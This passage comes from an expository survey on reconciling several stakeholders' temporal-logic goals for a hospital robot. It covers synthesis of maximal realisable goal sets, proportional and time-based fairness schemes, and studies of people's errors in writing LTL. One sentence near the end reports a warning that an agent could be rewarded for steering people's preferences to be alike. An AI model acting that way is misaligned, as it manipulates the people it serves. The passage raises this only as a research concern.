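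Stakeholders with separate agents would rarely have exactly opposite preferences. *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2024) also covers players who agree fully or in part, in deterministic turn-based games. If their preferences are identical, any pair of strategies that leads to a best reachable outcome is an equilibrium. A pair that leads to a worse outcome can also be an equilibrium if neither player can improve the outcome alone. If they agree only in part, a cooperative player first secures the best outcome available for itself and then chooses, among the ways of doing so, one that helps the other player most.

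## Guaranteeing as many objectives as possible

A hospital without reliable probabilities can again treat the environment as an opponent and look for guarantees. A set of wishes is realisable if some strategy fulfils all of them whatever the environment does. Synthesis automatically constructs such a strategy from the formulas.

Policies A, B and C guarantee no one's objective, because none of them satisfies any objective with probability 1. Even a probability of 1 may not be enough for a guarantee. If a door is open half the time at random, a robot that waits in front of it will get through with probability 1, but if the environment can behave in any way, the door could stay shut forever.

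If the hospital joins its three formulas with "and" and no strategy can guarantee all three, ordinary synthesis software reports only that the specification is unrealisable. Two papers from 2026 show how to work out what the robot can still guarantee.

### Solving the game backwards

Synthesis treats the robot's task as a game on the product of the stakeholders' automata. In each round, the robot chooses an action, the environment responds, and the two choices determine the next state. The robot wins when it reaches a state where all the wishes in question hold, and it can stop there.

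Suppose the robot can leave the pharmacy by the main corridor or a service tunnel. If it takes the corridor, it can always satisfy the nurse and the officer, and if visitors keep out of its way, it also has time to charge twice, as the manager wants. The tunnel passes the chargers, but the robot has to move laundry to get through. It can then satisfy the officer and the manager but not the nurse.

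To check whether the nurse's wish is realisable, the algorithm starts with the states in which the wish already holds. It then adds every state in which the robot has an action that leads into this set whatever the environment does, and repeats this step until no more states qualify. The main corridor's clear and blocked states both join the set, so the pharmacy does too. If the starting state ends up in the set, the wish is realisable, and the actions found at each step form a strategy. The running time grows linearly with the number of states.

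The same computation shows that the three wishes are not realisable together. The robot can fulfil all three from the clear corridor but not from the blocked one, and the environment determines which one the robot faces.

### One computation for every set of wishes

To find the best realisable set, a planner could solve a separate game for each set, which means up to 8 games for three wishes and 131,072 for seventeen. Weinhuber and colleagues replace these games with one backward computation over pairs of a state and a set of wishes. It starts with the pairs in which every wish in the set already holds. The algorithm then adds a pair if the robot has an action after which it can still guarantee the same set, whatever the environment does.

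The pharmacy example has the same structure as one in their paper. The results are:

| State | Maximal sets that the robot can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Main corridor, clear | Nurse, officer and manager |
| Main corridor, blocked | Nurse and officer |
| Tunnel | Officer and manager |
| Pharmacy | Nurse and officer, or officer and manager |

The table lists only maximal sets, to which the robot can't add another wish, because a strategy that guarantees a set also guarantees all its subsets. The software uses this fact to store many sets in one Boolean formula. Each wish has a variable, which is true if the set contains that wish. For the pharmacy, the formula is "not both the nurse and the manager", which covers all six realisable sets.

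A maximal set is not always the largest. A robot might be able to guarantee either one person's goal or four other people's goals, and both sets would be maximal. In the experiments, the tool returns a set with as many goals as possible. At the pharmacy, two sets tie, and the paper gives no rule for choosing between the nurse and the manager.

Weinhuber and colleagues compared their tool with an older method that tried sets of objectives in order of size and skipped any that contained a set already known to be unrealisable. They report speed-ups of up to two orders of magnitude, but the only speed-up above 100-fold was on a game with 16 states, which the older method solved in about a hundredth of a second. In the 21 tests that took the older method more than a second, the new tool was between 1.6 and 20 times as fast. The largest robot-navigation test had 17 goals and about 100 million states,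 and the new tool solved it in 17 minutes instead of 47.

The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, like synthesis for a single formula, so no method can avoid doubly exponential running time in the worst case. Hausmann, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* that the automata rarely grow that much in practice. Their solvers extend the approach to robots that never stop.

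### Promising particular goals or a number of goals

A robot can sometimes achieve more goals if it doesn't promise any particular one. In *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026) describe a robot with five equally valuable goals, each to visit a different room. One path leads to Room 1. The other leads to a switch, which the environment uses to determine whether the robot can visit Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5.

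A max-guarantee strategy maximises the total value of the goals that the robot is certain to achieve, so the robot takes the path to Room 1. A max-observation strategy maximises the lowest total value the robot can end up with, so the robot takes the path to the switch, where it is certain to visit two rooms, although nobody can say in advance which two.

An incremental max-observation strategy maximises this minimum again after every possible history. Suppose the robot has visited Room 2 and can either continue to Room 3 or take a route that lets it visit Rooms 4 and 5. Both choices meet the original minimum of two rooms, but the second now ensures three, so the incremental strategy takes it.

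Even an incremental strategy compares only worst cases. At the pharmacy, both routes guarantee at least two wishes. The main corridor sometimes allows a third, but the strategy may still choose the tunnel.

For max-guarantee, Cao and colleagues solve a game for each set of goals in turn, in decreasing order of value. For max-observation, they solve a game for each possible total value, and the robot wins by reaching any state in which the fulfilled goals are worth at least that total. Both problems are 2EXPTIME-complete, so neither is harder in the worst case than ordinary synthesis.

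Under the paper's definition, a run satisfies a goal's formula if any initial part of the run does. The officer's formula holds after the first harmless step, so a robot that broke the rule an hour later would still satisfy the formula. The algorithms avoid this problem by checking all the goals in the same final state. Since a hospital robot can't end its shift early, the hospital should also accept only final states in which the shift is over.

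Cao and colleagues tested their methods on 1,145 unrealisable specifications from a synthesis competition, each of which they split into between 2 and 50 goals. Within five minutes per specification, the max-guarantee method solved 1,060, and the three max-observation methods each solved between 1,005 and 1,008. Max-observation is slower when many combinations of goals reach the same total, such as the 4,845 ways to fulfil 16 goals out of 20. Max-observation achieved a higher value than max-guarantee in only 16 cases. That share could differ for goals from separate people, because each benchmark was originally a single specification.

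### Earlier work on partial success

Earlier researchers also looked for ways to weaken a goal without dropping it. *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu, 2019) extends a method from *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018). The designer divides the specification into hard requirements, which must hold, and soft ones, which the system should violate as little as possible. Most previous planners of this kind assumed no opponent would interfere, so they only had to find the best path through a graph.

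Their basic method grades soft requirements of the form "always φ" on infinite traces. The best result is that φ always holds, followed by φ holding from some point on, then infinitely often, then only finitely many times. A solver then searches for the best system of a given size and raises the size limit if necessary. The designer can also set priorities or weights.

If the officer's soft requirement is "no breach at any step", the second grade allows breaches as long as they eventually stop. The third grade is much weaker, since a robot that commits a breach at every other step still satisfies it. A weakened goal may still be better for its owner than no goal.

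Ranking the goals can reduce the amount of search needed. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) considers an agent that receives a new goal that conflicts with its current ones. If all the goals are equally important, finding a maximal realisable subset may require trying exponentially many combinations. The paper's simpler alternative is to rank them and keep the highest-priority goals that are jointly realisable. If the hospital ranked wishes by the date it received them, earliest first, newcomers would always lose such conflicts.

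### Counting goals instead of people

Cao and colleagues add up the values of goals regardless of whose they are, and Weinhuber and colleagues' tool maximises the number of goals. If the goals belong to different people, these rules can leave the same person out every time.

Suppose a shift lasts six hours. Reaching each person's department takes an hour, and each task there takes another hour. The nurse and the officer have two tasks each and the manager has one, so doing everything would take eight hours. The table shows the maximal sets of tasks that the robot can guarantee.

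| Tasks | Goals met | Goals met if the manager submits three formulas | Total if each person has a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of the nurse's and both of the officer's | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Both of the nurse's and the manager's | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Both of the officer's and the manager's | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| One of the nurse's, one of the officer's and the manager's | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Maximising the number of goals selects the first row in every shift, so the manager never gets anything. As with weighted sums, the manager can gain influence by splitting the task into several formulas. If the task is to charge twice, the manager can write separate formulas for one charge, a charge followed by a break, and two charges, so that the same hour of work counts as three goals. Every set that includes the manager's task then contains more goals than the first row.

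Cao and colleagues' method limits each goal's weight to 1 but doesn't limit the total weight of one person's goals. The hospital could give each person a total weight of 1 and divide it equally among their formulas. The manager then gains nothing by splitting the task. But all four sets now have a total weight of 2, so the hospital still has no reason to prefer the set that serves everyone.

Changing the weights doesn't help if all of one person's tasks have the same weight. The last row's total is the average of the two totals above it, so it can never be higher than both. The hospital could give each person's second task a lower weight than their first. The last row would then have the highest total, but the hospital would have to decide in advance which task comes first. On a day when the robot could do only the second one, that person would have little influence.

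It is better to score the whole set of fulfilled goals, for instance by counting the people who have at least one goal fulfilled. This score selects the last row. Weinhuber and colleagues' method can support such a rule because it computes all the realisable sets before anyone chooses one. The basic max-observation method can also support it, because each game requires only the set of final states that score high enough.

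Max-observation guarantees a number of goals, but it doesn't guarantee that each person gets one. Suppose Rooms 2 and 3 in the earlier example belong to the nurse, Rooms 4 and 5 to the officer, and Room 1 to the manager. The robot will always visit two rooms, but if the switch always points the same way, the robot may never visit either of the officer's rooms. Cao and colleagues also describe a combined method that guarantees chosen goals first and then maximises the observed value. The hospital could use it to guarantee one goal for each person, if those goals are jointly realisable.

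Elections to committees raise the same problem. In an example from *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025), 60 people approve of one set of ten items and 40 people approve of a different ten. Choosing the ten items with the most approvals gives the 40 people nothing, while a proportional choice would include six from the first set and four from the second. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014) proposes a minimum standard. If n voters elect k candidates, then in every group of at least n/k voters who all approve of the same candidate, at least one voter should approve of a winner. *The Price of Justified Representation* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2021) studies how much this standard can reduce the total number of approvals. In the hospital, serving everyone reduces the number of completed tasks from four to three.

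The robot cannot combine tasks as freely as voters can combine candidates, because some combinations of tasks are not realisable. *A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making* (2023) allows for this by taking any family of feasible sets as given. Under its rule, a person is entitled to one goal if, for every feasible set T, either T stays feasible when one of that person's goals is added, or the person's share of the population is greater than 1/(|T| + 1), where |T| is the number of goals in T.

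In the six-hour shift, any set of one or two tasks leaves time for the manager's task. For a set T of three or more tasks, 1/(|T| + 1) is at most 1/4, which is less than the manager's share of 1/3. The manager is therefore entitled to one goal. The nurse and the officer are too, and only the last row of the table satisfies all three.

This rule also has limits. Suppose each person has one wish, and the robot can fulfil either the nurse's and the officer's or only the manager's. The manager's share of 1/3 does not exceed 1/(2 + 1), so the rule gives the manager no entitlement. No rule can fulfil all three wishes in a single shift. To give the manager a chance, the hospital would have to choose at random or give the manager a turn on another day.

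### Finding conflicts before synthesis

Rewriting conflicting objectives may avoid the need to drop any of them. Requirements engineering, the study of what a system should do, has methods for finding such conflicts in advance. *ACoRe* (2023) describes three stages: identifying conflicts, assessing how likely and how serious they are, and resolving them.

These conflicts arise only in certain circumstances. *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm* (2021) gives the example of a mine where a pump should run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane. The two goals are compatible unless high water and methane occur at the same time. The formula F(h ∧ m), where h means high water and m means methane, is called a boundary condition. If it is true, the goals cannot all hold, but the rest can if the designer drops any one of them.

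If the disinfection station breaks down for the rest of the shift after the hospital robot has been in the isolation room, the robot can't deliver medicine to a ward without breaking the officer's rule. Synthesis has to account for every possible behaviour of the environment, however rare, so the nurse's and the officer's wishes may be jointly unrealisable. Dropping one wish would give it up in every shift. An exception for this case, such as a handover at the ward door, could preserve both wishes the rest of the time.

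Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, look for such conflicts in rules of the form "when this happens, do that within a time limit, unless". In one example, a rule requires a robot that helps people dress to open the curtains within 40 minutes of a call for support. Another rule forbids it to open them for 30 minutes after a dressed user makes a curtain request. If the request comes 5 minutes after the call, the robot can wait until the ban ends and still meet the deadline. If the request comes 10 minutes after the call and the curtains are still closed, the ban covers all the time left before the deadline.

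Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a psychologist and three engineers, wrote 233 rules for nine systems and reviewed them by hand. The software then took less than a minute per system to find 20 more conflicts, each between two or three rules, that arise only in particular situations. The participants fixed all the problems it found, including gaps and redundancies, mostly by adding or refining rules, and only 10 per cent of the changes were deletions. The participants were also co-authors of the paper, and the method does not cover every kind of situational conflict.

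If no exception resolves the conflict, someone has to give up a wish. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a planning assistant that shows the user the smallest sets of goals that cannot all be achieved together, and the smallest sets whose removal would resolve all the conflicts. In its example, a parent cannot both cook dinner and take the children to an evening match, so the parent chooses one. At the pharmacy, the nurse's wish conflicts with the manager's. Removing either would resolve the conflict, but the wishes belong to different people, so the hospital needs to decide who chooses.

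## Fairness between stakeholders over time

A robot that can't serve everyone in one shift can make up for it in a later one, but people may still object to the order in which it serves them. Alamdari and colleagues compare two plans for sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries. Under the cheaper plan, country A receives 20,000 doses in each of the first two months, and country B receives 20,000 in each of the next two. Under the other plan, each country receives 10,000 doses a month for four months. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but under the cheaper one, people in B wait two months while A receives all the vaccine.

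Each country's own objective can be Markovian here, for instance a reward of 1 per dose. Fairness between the countries still depends on history, because the fairest destination for the next shipment depends on where the earlier ones went. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example with two people. It uses generalised Gini welfare, which sorts people's totals and gives the lowest total the largest weight. Suppose the weights are 2 and 1, the totals so far are 10 and 2, and the agent can give one more unit to either person. Serving the second person scores 2 × 3 + 10 = 16, and serving the first scores 2 × 2 + 11 = 15. If the totals were 2 and 10, the agent should serve the first person instead, so it has to remember the totals.

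### What to measure, and when

Alamdari and colleagues define a fairness scheme with three parts:

- The status function U takes the history so far and returns one number per stakeholder, such as the doses received.
- The filter function B selects the moments at which to assess fairness.
- The extended aggregation function W turns the sequence of status lists from those moments into one score.

A policy's score is the expected score of its traces, so the scheme measures welfare before taking the expectation.

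Long-term fairness depends only on the status at the end. Periodic fairness depends on the status every p steps, and anytime fairness depends on the status at every step. Bounded fairness depends on the status when certain events occur, such as the delivery of each additional million doses.

Suppose three children, A, B and C, receive six doughnuts one at a time. Each assessment records the smallest number of doughnuts that any child has received, and the periodic and anytime scores add up these numbers. If A receives the first two doughnuts, B the next two and C the last two, the smallest counts after each doughnut are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, which add up to 3.

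| Order | Long-term | Periodic (every 3 steps) | Anytime | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A A B B C C | 2 | 2 | 3 | −32 |
| A B C A B C | 2 | 3 | 5 | −8 |
| A B C C B A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The long-term score is the same for all three orders. The periodic and anytime scores are lower for the first order but the same for the other two, even though C goes last in both rounds of the second order and first in the second round of the third order. The smallest count doesn't record which child was behind, so these scores can't reward the agent for compensating that child later.

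The last column uses another of Alamdari and colleagues' aggregation functions. For each child, it sums how far the child's count is above or below the average at each of the six steps. It then squares the three sums, adds the squares and negates the total. In the second order, the sums are +2 for A, 0 for B and −2 for C. In the third, they are all 0 because each child's advantages and disadvantages cancel out.

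### Nash welfare

Many schemes score each assessment by Nash welfare, which is the product of people's values or, in some papers, the geometric mean, which gives the same ranking. For the hospital's satisfaction probabilities, the products are:

| Policy | Nurse × officer × manager | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.10 | 0.081 |
| B | 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60 | 0.216 |
| C | 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.50 | 0.1425 |

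Under Nash welfare, the hospital would choose B, as it would under max-min. The two rules differ if the hospital can mix policies. Under max-min, the robot still follows B in every shift, but the Nash product is highest, at about 0.218, when the robot follows A in 13 per cent of shifts and B in the rest. The nurse and the officer then each have a probability of 0.64, and the manager has a probability of 0.53. This mix has a higher product than B alone because the proportional gains for the nurse and the officer outweigh the manager's proportional loss.

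Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that rescaling one person's rewards does not change which policy has the highest Nash welfare. If the nurse's machine gave a reward of 10 instead of 1, all three products would be ten times as large and B's would still be the highest, whereas the same change switched the policy with the highest equal-weight sum from A to C. However, the zero point matters. If the officer's machine gives a penalty of 1 for a breach, the officer's values become negative and the products become −0.009 for A, −0.144 for B and −0.333 for C, so A has the highest product.

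The hospital can also use Nash welfare to choose a policy for each shift based on earlier shifts. Suppose that in ten shifts the robot has fulfilled the manager's wish once and the nurse's and the officer's nine times each. One more success would double the manager's count but raise either of the others by only a ninth. Over the next shift, the expected increase in the logarithm of the product of the three counts is 0.26 under A, 0.54 under B and 0.48 under C, so the robot should follow B. If the officer had the single success instead, A would be best, and if the nurse had it, C would be.

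Klassen and colleagues apply Nash welfare across time as well as across people. In their example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten restaurants, it counts how many so far have been of each friend's preferred type, and the final score is the product of all these counts. Suppose each restaurant suits exactly one friend. If two of the first ten restaurants and two of the next ten suit each friend, the score is 2⁵ × 4⁵ = 32,768. But if none of the first ten suits one of the friends, the score is zero whatever happens later, so the assistant has no further reason to be fair. Alamdari and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by adding 1 to each count before multiplying.

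### How much the agent has to remember

Alamdari and colleagues make the status function Markovian by adding memory to the state, as in the product construction. They prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when the status function has finitely many possible values and, for each value, a finite automaton can recognise the histories that produce it. A count that can grow forever does not meet these conditions. In a run of fixed length a finite memory always exists, but it may be large. For example, a memory that tracks how many doughnuts each of five people has received needs about 97 million states if they share up to 100 doughnuts.

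The agent can use a smaller memory if that memory still determines the score. Suppose a bank makes up to 40 loans and is scored only on the gap between two groups' loan counts. The gap has 81 possible values, while the pair of counts has 861. Gaps are not enough to compute Nash welfare, which is different for three children with no doughnuts than for three children with five each, even though the gaps are zero in both cases. Periodic assessment adds a counter with p values to track when the next assessment is due.

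The best policy may need less memory than computing the score does. If all the children are always present, taking turns gives the highest Nash welfare at every step, and the agent only has to remember whose turn it is. If children are sometimes absent, it also has to remember who has fallen behind.

### Learning from imagined histories

An agent that learns by trial and error rarely sees the same combination of counts twice. Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm, FairQCM, gets more out of each real step. It extends Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, and works as follows:

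1. The agent picks some alternative memory states, such as counts in which everyone has received one or two more doughnuts.
2. It takes an action and observes the next state of the environment.
3. For each alternative memory state, it calculates the new memory and the reward that the same action and next state would have produced.
4. It updates its estimates from the real experience and all the imagined ones.

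Alamdari and colleagues adapted step 3 from a similar shortcut for reward machines. The agent has to pick the alternative histories before it sees the outcome. If it imagined them only after winning a lottery, for example, it would overestimate the chance of winning. With this precaution, the algorithm converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions for Q-learning.

The first experiment simulates a shop that bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8, and a doughnut for an absent customer goes to waste. The reward at each step is the logarithm of Nash welfare, or zero if the doughnut was wasted. FairQCM stored all the counts. The other learning agents had different memories:

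- Full stored all the counts but imagined no other histories.
- Min stored each count minus the lowest.
- Reset stored the counts and set them to zero whenever they were all equal.
- RNN had no separate memory but used a recurrent neural network to retain information about the past.

FairQCM achieved higher Nash welfare than all of them. A smaller version, with three customers and a table of values instead of a neural network, gave a similar result. Min and Reset were at a disadvantage because they discard the totals this reward depends on.

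In the second experiment, a bank lends to four applicants in two groups, with initial repayment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. It must make a profit of at least 10 per cent while keeping the two groups' loan counts close. FairQCM stored only the difference between these counts, which is enough to compute the fairness score, and again did best. Every method met the profit target.

Full has the same memory as FairQCM in the doughnut shop, and Min has the same memory as FairQCM in the bank, so these comparisons nearly isolate the effect of the imagined histories. However, FairQCM's updates in the doughnut shop used batches of 2,048 experiences, while Full's used 64. The result therefore shows that FairQCM learns more from each real step, but not that it needs less computation.

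### Longer runs and later methods

The memory problem gets worse as runs get longer. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) proposes that the agent gradually forget old allocations. At each step, the agent multiplies each person's remembered total by a factor γₚ below 1 and adds what the person has just received. If nobody can receive more than 1 per step, the remembered total never exceeds 1/(1 − γₚ). With γₚ = 0.99, an allocation loses half its weight after about 69 steps.

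If totals are stored in increments of 0.1, each person's full total can take about 100,000 values after 10,000 time steps, while the discounted total can take about 1,000. But if the increments are too coarse, the discounted total may never decay. With γₚ = 0.99, for example, a discounted total of 4 falls to 3.96 after one time step, and the agent may round this back to 4 every time.

Kumar and Yeoh compared agents with full totals, discounted totals and no memory in a setting with ten people, two of whom always benefited greatly from whatever they received. Agents with full totals learned to be fair in runs of up to 500 steps. In runs of 10,000 steps, they did no better than agents with no memory, while agents with discounted totals still kept inequality low. The best discount factor, γₚ, depended on the welfare function. Nash welfare needed only 0.9, but max-min needed 0.99 because its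 reward changes only when the worst-off person's total does. The experiment did not include agents that remember the gaps between people's totals, which would also stay small as long as the agent treated everyone about equally.

Fan and colleagues prove that getting within a certain constant factor of the best expected Nash welfare is NP-hard, even with perfect information and no randomness in the environment. The proof turns the problem of dividing indivisible items among people into an MDP in which the agent considers one item at a time and chooses who gets it. The result is consistent with FairQCM's convergence, because the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of people. By contrast, a planner can efficiently maximise the Nash welfare of people's expected returns.

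Fan and colleagues' algorithm records the rewards each person has received, adds the estimated future rewards for each action, and chooses the action with the highest resulting welfare. In two simulated environments, it did much better than both the best fixed weights and a version that did not use past rewards when choosing actions.

Siddique and colleagues add fairness to an agent that has already learned to maximise total reward. They leave the original policy unchanged and train a second network, which takes everyone's accumulated rewards as input and raises the probability of actions that would improve welfare. In a simulation of two endangered species, this produced more balanced populations than retraining the agent for fairness. The results were weaker in a task with four crops, where the agent was meant to harvest some of each.

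| Agent | Total harvest reward | Reward from the least-harvested crop |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 700 | 0.01 |
| Original with the second network | 804 | 0.03 |
| Retrained for fairness | 483 | 52 |

The second network raised the total but left at least one crop almost unharvested. The table covers only PPO, and with the other two learning algorithms, even retraining left the least-harvested crop close to zero. The theory also has a gap, because the paper aims to maximise the welfare of expected returns but its main equivalence theorem concerns expected welfare, which can favour a different policy.

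### Fairness across repeated votes

Researchers study a similar problem in repeated voting. Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh (2023), in *Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting*, give the example of a council that replaces a third of its members each year. A voter who supports none of this year's winners may still be satisfied because they support members elected earlier, and a group too small for a permanent seat might deserve a seat every few years.

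They distinguish three kinds of standard. Global standards, such as long-term fairness, apply to the whole sequence of results, and local ones, such as periodic or anytime fairness, apply at set intervals. Frequency-based standards limit how long a person can go without a sufficiently good result. The hospital could use one to require that nobody's wish fails five shifts in a row. The robot would need little memory for this, because it only has to count the shifts since each person's last success. Each count has six possible values, one of which records a violation, so three people give 6³ = 216 combinations.

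The voting framework also allows preferences that depend on earlier decisions, such as not wanting to eat at the same restaurant twice in a row. But in many voting models, the options in one round do not depend on what won before, whereas in an MDP, today's action can determine what is possible tomorrow. A robot that promises the manager a turn on Friday may have to start preparing on Thursday, to the nurse's disadvantage.

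### When stakeholders dispute the scheme

A fairness scheme does not settle a dispute if the stakeholders disagree about the scheme. Country A has no reason to object to an assessment at the end of the vaccine programme, while country B would want one every month. They may also disagree about the status function. If A has twice as many people as B, giving each country 40,000 doses is equal by number of doses but not by doses per person.

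Kumar and Yeoh describe a similar dispute about people who arrive late. Suppose Alice receives one unit per step for ten steps before Bob joins, and the agent then serves whoever has the lower remembered total. With full memory, Bob receives the next ten units. With a past discount factor of γₚ = 0.9, he receives five before Alice gets another. If the agent counts only from Bob's arrival, they take turns immediately. Bob may think he deserves to catch up, while Alice may reply that she took nothing from him.

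Alamdari and colleagues want a trained domain expert to design the criteria in good faith. An expert can explain what each scheme would lead to, but expertise doesn't settle whether Bob should catch up. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) raises the same difficulty for evaluating AI systems. It notes that criteria reflecting the range of views in one group of evaluators may not reflect the range in another, and leaves the problem open.

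Stakeholders can sometimes agree on a policy without agreeing on a scheme. In the doughnut table, the order A B C C B A scores at least as well as the others in every column. Equal monthly deliveries of vaccine also do at least as well as the cheaper plan under both long-term and monthly assessment, but someone still has to decide whether they are worth the extra cost. When the schemes favour different policies, the stakeholders need a rule for combining schemes, and they may disagree about that too.

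Stakeholders still have to choose the welfare weights, but they can do so after training. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) trains one network that takes the weights as an input, so stakeholders can compare the policies that different weights produce before they choose.

Preferences may also change while the agent is acting, and the agent may influence them. Klassen and colleagues warn that an agent could have an incentive to make people want the same things, because similar preferences are easier to satisfy than diverse ones. A status function that measures only current satisfaction would reward the agent for doing so. Klassen and colleagues suggest looking for schemes in the ways people already share things over time, such as taking turns and queuing. An ordinary queue gives Bob no credit for the time before he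 joined.

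## How well people write and check formal specifications

Every aggregation rule and fairness scheme starts from the stakeholders' formulas. If a formula doesn't match what its author meant, the robot will pursue the wrong objective, and no later step will correct the mistake. Several studies have tested how well people write and check temporal logic.

### Writing, explaining and judging formulas

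Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began their work after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL at a research talk, and neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of LTL noticed. They ran four rounds of tests. In the first, 90 students in an applied logic course wrote questions for one another, and the wrong answers suggested which misconceptions to look for. The later rounds tested 57 students, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

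Participants in the later rounds translated English sentences into LTL, translated LTL formulas into English, and judged whether a given trace satisfied a given formula. The questions were about simple things, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers. The last column gives the number of errors that Greenman and colleagues list, divided by the number of answers.

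| Group | English to LTL | LTL to English | Judging traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47 | 23 | 12 |
| 29 researchers | 28 | 15 | 3 |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47 | 24 | 14 |

The tasks are not equally hard, since someone guessing would get half of the trace questions right. But every group did worst at the first task, which is the one a stakeholder has to do to instruct a robot.

Two of the researchers sorted the wrong answers under eleven labels. Three cover missing parentheses, reasonable readings of an ambiguous question, and answers too confused to classify. The other eight describe errors of meaning. The table illustrates six of these with hospital formulas and gives the number of times each occurred when participants wrote formulas.

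| Error | Wish | Formula written | What the formula requires | Times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always" missing or added | After the isolation room, no wards until disinfection | i → (¬w W d) | Nothing, unless the robot starts in the isolation room | 64 |
| Too few constraints | Exactly one delivery of medicine | F(m ∧ X G ¬m) | A last delivery, after any number of earlier ones | 42 |
| Wrong temporal operator | No laundry until the medicine arrives | (G ¬l) U m | Medicine, and no laundry all shift unless the medicine arrives at the first step | 25 |
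| Wrong connective or proposition | No laundry in the isolation room | G(i ∧ ¬l) | The robot stays in the isolation room all shift | 17 |
| Right condition, wrong step | Disinfection one step after the isolation room | G(i → d) | Disinfection during the visit | 17 |
| "Eventually" missing or added | The robot charges at some point | c | The robot is on the charger at the first step | 13 |

The second error could give a patient a double dose. If the robot delivers medicine at the first and third steps of a four-step shift, the formula is true because no delivery follows the one at the third step. Two formal methods researchers and 15 students made this mistake. They seem to have thought "eventually" referred to the first delivery, but it can refer to any of them.

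### A misread "until"

The remaining two errors concern "until". Participants rarely made these errors when writing formulas but often made them when reading formulas. In 21 explanations and 11 trace judgments, participants assumed that the first condition must stop when the second begins. Greenman and colleagues call this error the exclusive until.

Suppose the hospital's pharmacist wants the robot to wait on the charger until someone requests medicine, and then to leave. Let r mean that a request arrives. The pharmacist writes c U r, and the robot produces this trace:

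| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the charger (c) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Request arrives (r) | no | no | yes | no | no |

The request arrives at step 3 and the robot is on the charger at every step before that, so the trace satisfies the formula. The formula doesn't constrain what the robot does from step 3 onwards, so the robot can ignore the request.

The pharmacist meant c U (r ∧ ¬c), which this trace violates. However, that formula requires the robot to be off the charger at the step when the request arrives, before it can react. Changing it to c U (r ∧ X ¬c) gives the robot one step to leave. But if a second request arrives at step 5 and the robot leaves at step 6, the new formula is true even though the robot ignored the first request. The formula (c ∧ ¬r) U (r ∧ X ¬c) works because its second r can only be the first request.

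The other misreading is to treat "until" as weak until, which doesn't require the second condition ever to hold. This was the most common error in judging traces, with 40 cases. An officer who misread the operator this way might write G(i → (¬w U d)) when she needs W. The robot would then have to disinfect itself even if it didn't go near a ward for the rest of the shift, perhaps using time it could have spent on the manager's second charge.

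The wording of a language can also mislead people. Some students used a version of LTL in which the next operator was called "after" and a space between two terms meant "and". "l after m" looks like the nurse's wish for laundry after medicine, but it means that the robot handles laundry now and delivers medicine at the next step. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator "next_state" in the last round, and their data suggest that this helped. The language's maintainers also agreed to stop using a space to mean "and".

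### Errors on finite traces

People make some errors that are specific to LTLf, the finite-trace logic that the hospital's formulas use. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues gave LTLf questions to two classes at a British university and to people connected with a research symposium on finite-trace logics. They also gave standard LTL questions to beginners in an American course on embedded systems, before and after a lecture on LTL. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

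| Group | Writing formulas | Explaining formulas | Judging traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| British students, 2023 | 21 | 16 | 2 |
| British students, 2024 | 25 | 16 | 3 |
| Symposium | 34 | 20 | 8 |
| Beginners, before the lecture | 66 | 48 | 27 |
| Beginners, after the lecture | 63 | 39 | 20 |

The symposium results show that experts still make errors when they write LTLf formulas quickly and without software to check them. The results do not show that experts understand LTLf less well than students, because the students had just had a lecture on it and did the test as homework, while people at the symposium had 15 minutes, no explanation of the logic and only some of the questions. The beginners may have learned more than their small improvement suggests, because the second test was harder.

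Some of the new errors come from overlooking the end of the trace. One question asked participants to explain a formula with the same form as

G(m → X(¬m ∧ X m)).

In the hospital, this would mean that each delivery of medicine is followed by a step without one and then by another delivery. Seven answers missed that the formula can be true on a finite trace only if there are no deliveries, since each delivery requires another two steps later and the shift has to end. A robot that maximised the probability of satisfying this formula would withhold all medicine.

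### Deciding whether a specification is good enough

A stakeholder checking a finished formula has to decide whether it excludes every unacceptable trace. This is harder than judging one trace, because many traces can satisfy the same formula. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this kind of validation in *STL* with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person saw 30 pairs, each with a game position and a specification in signal temporal logic. In the game, capture the flag on a grid, the blue team had to take a flag home without meeting a red player.

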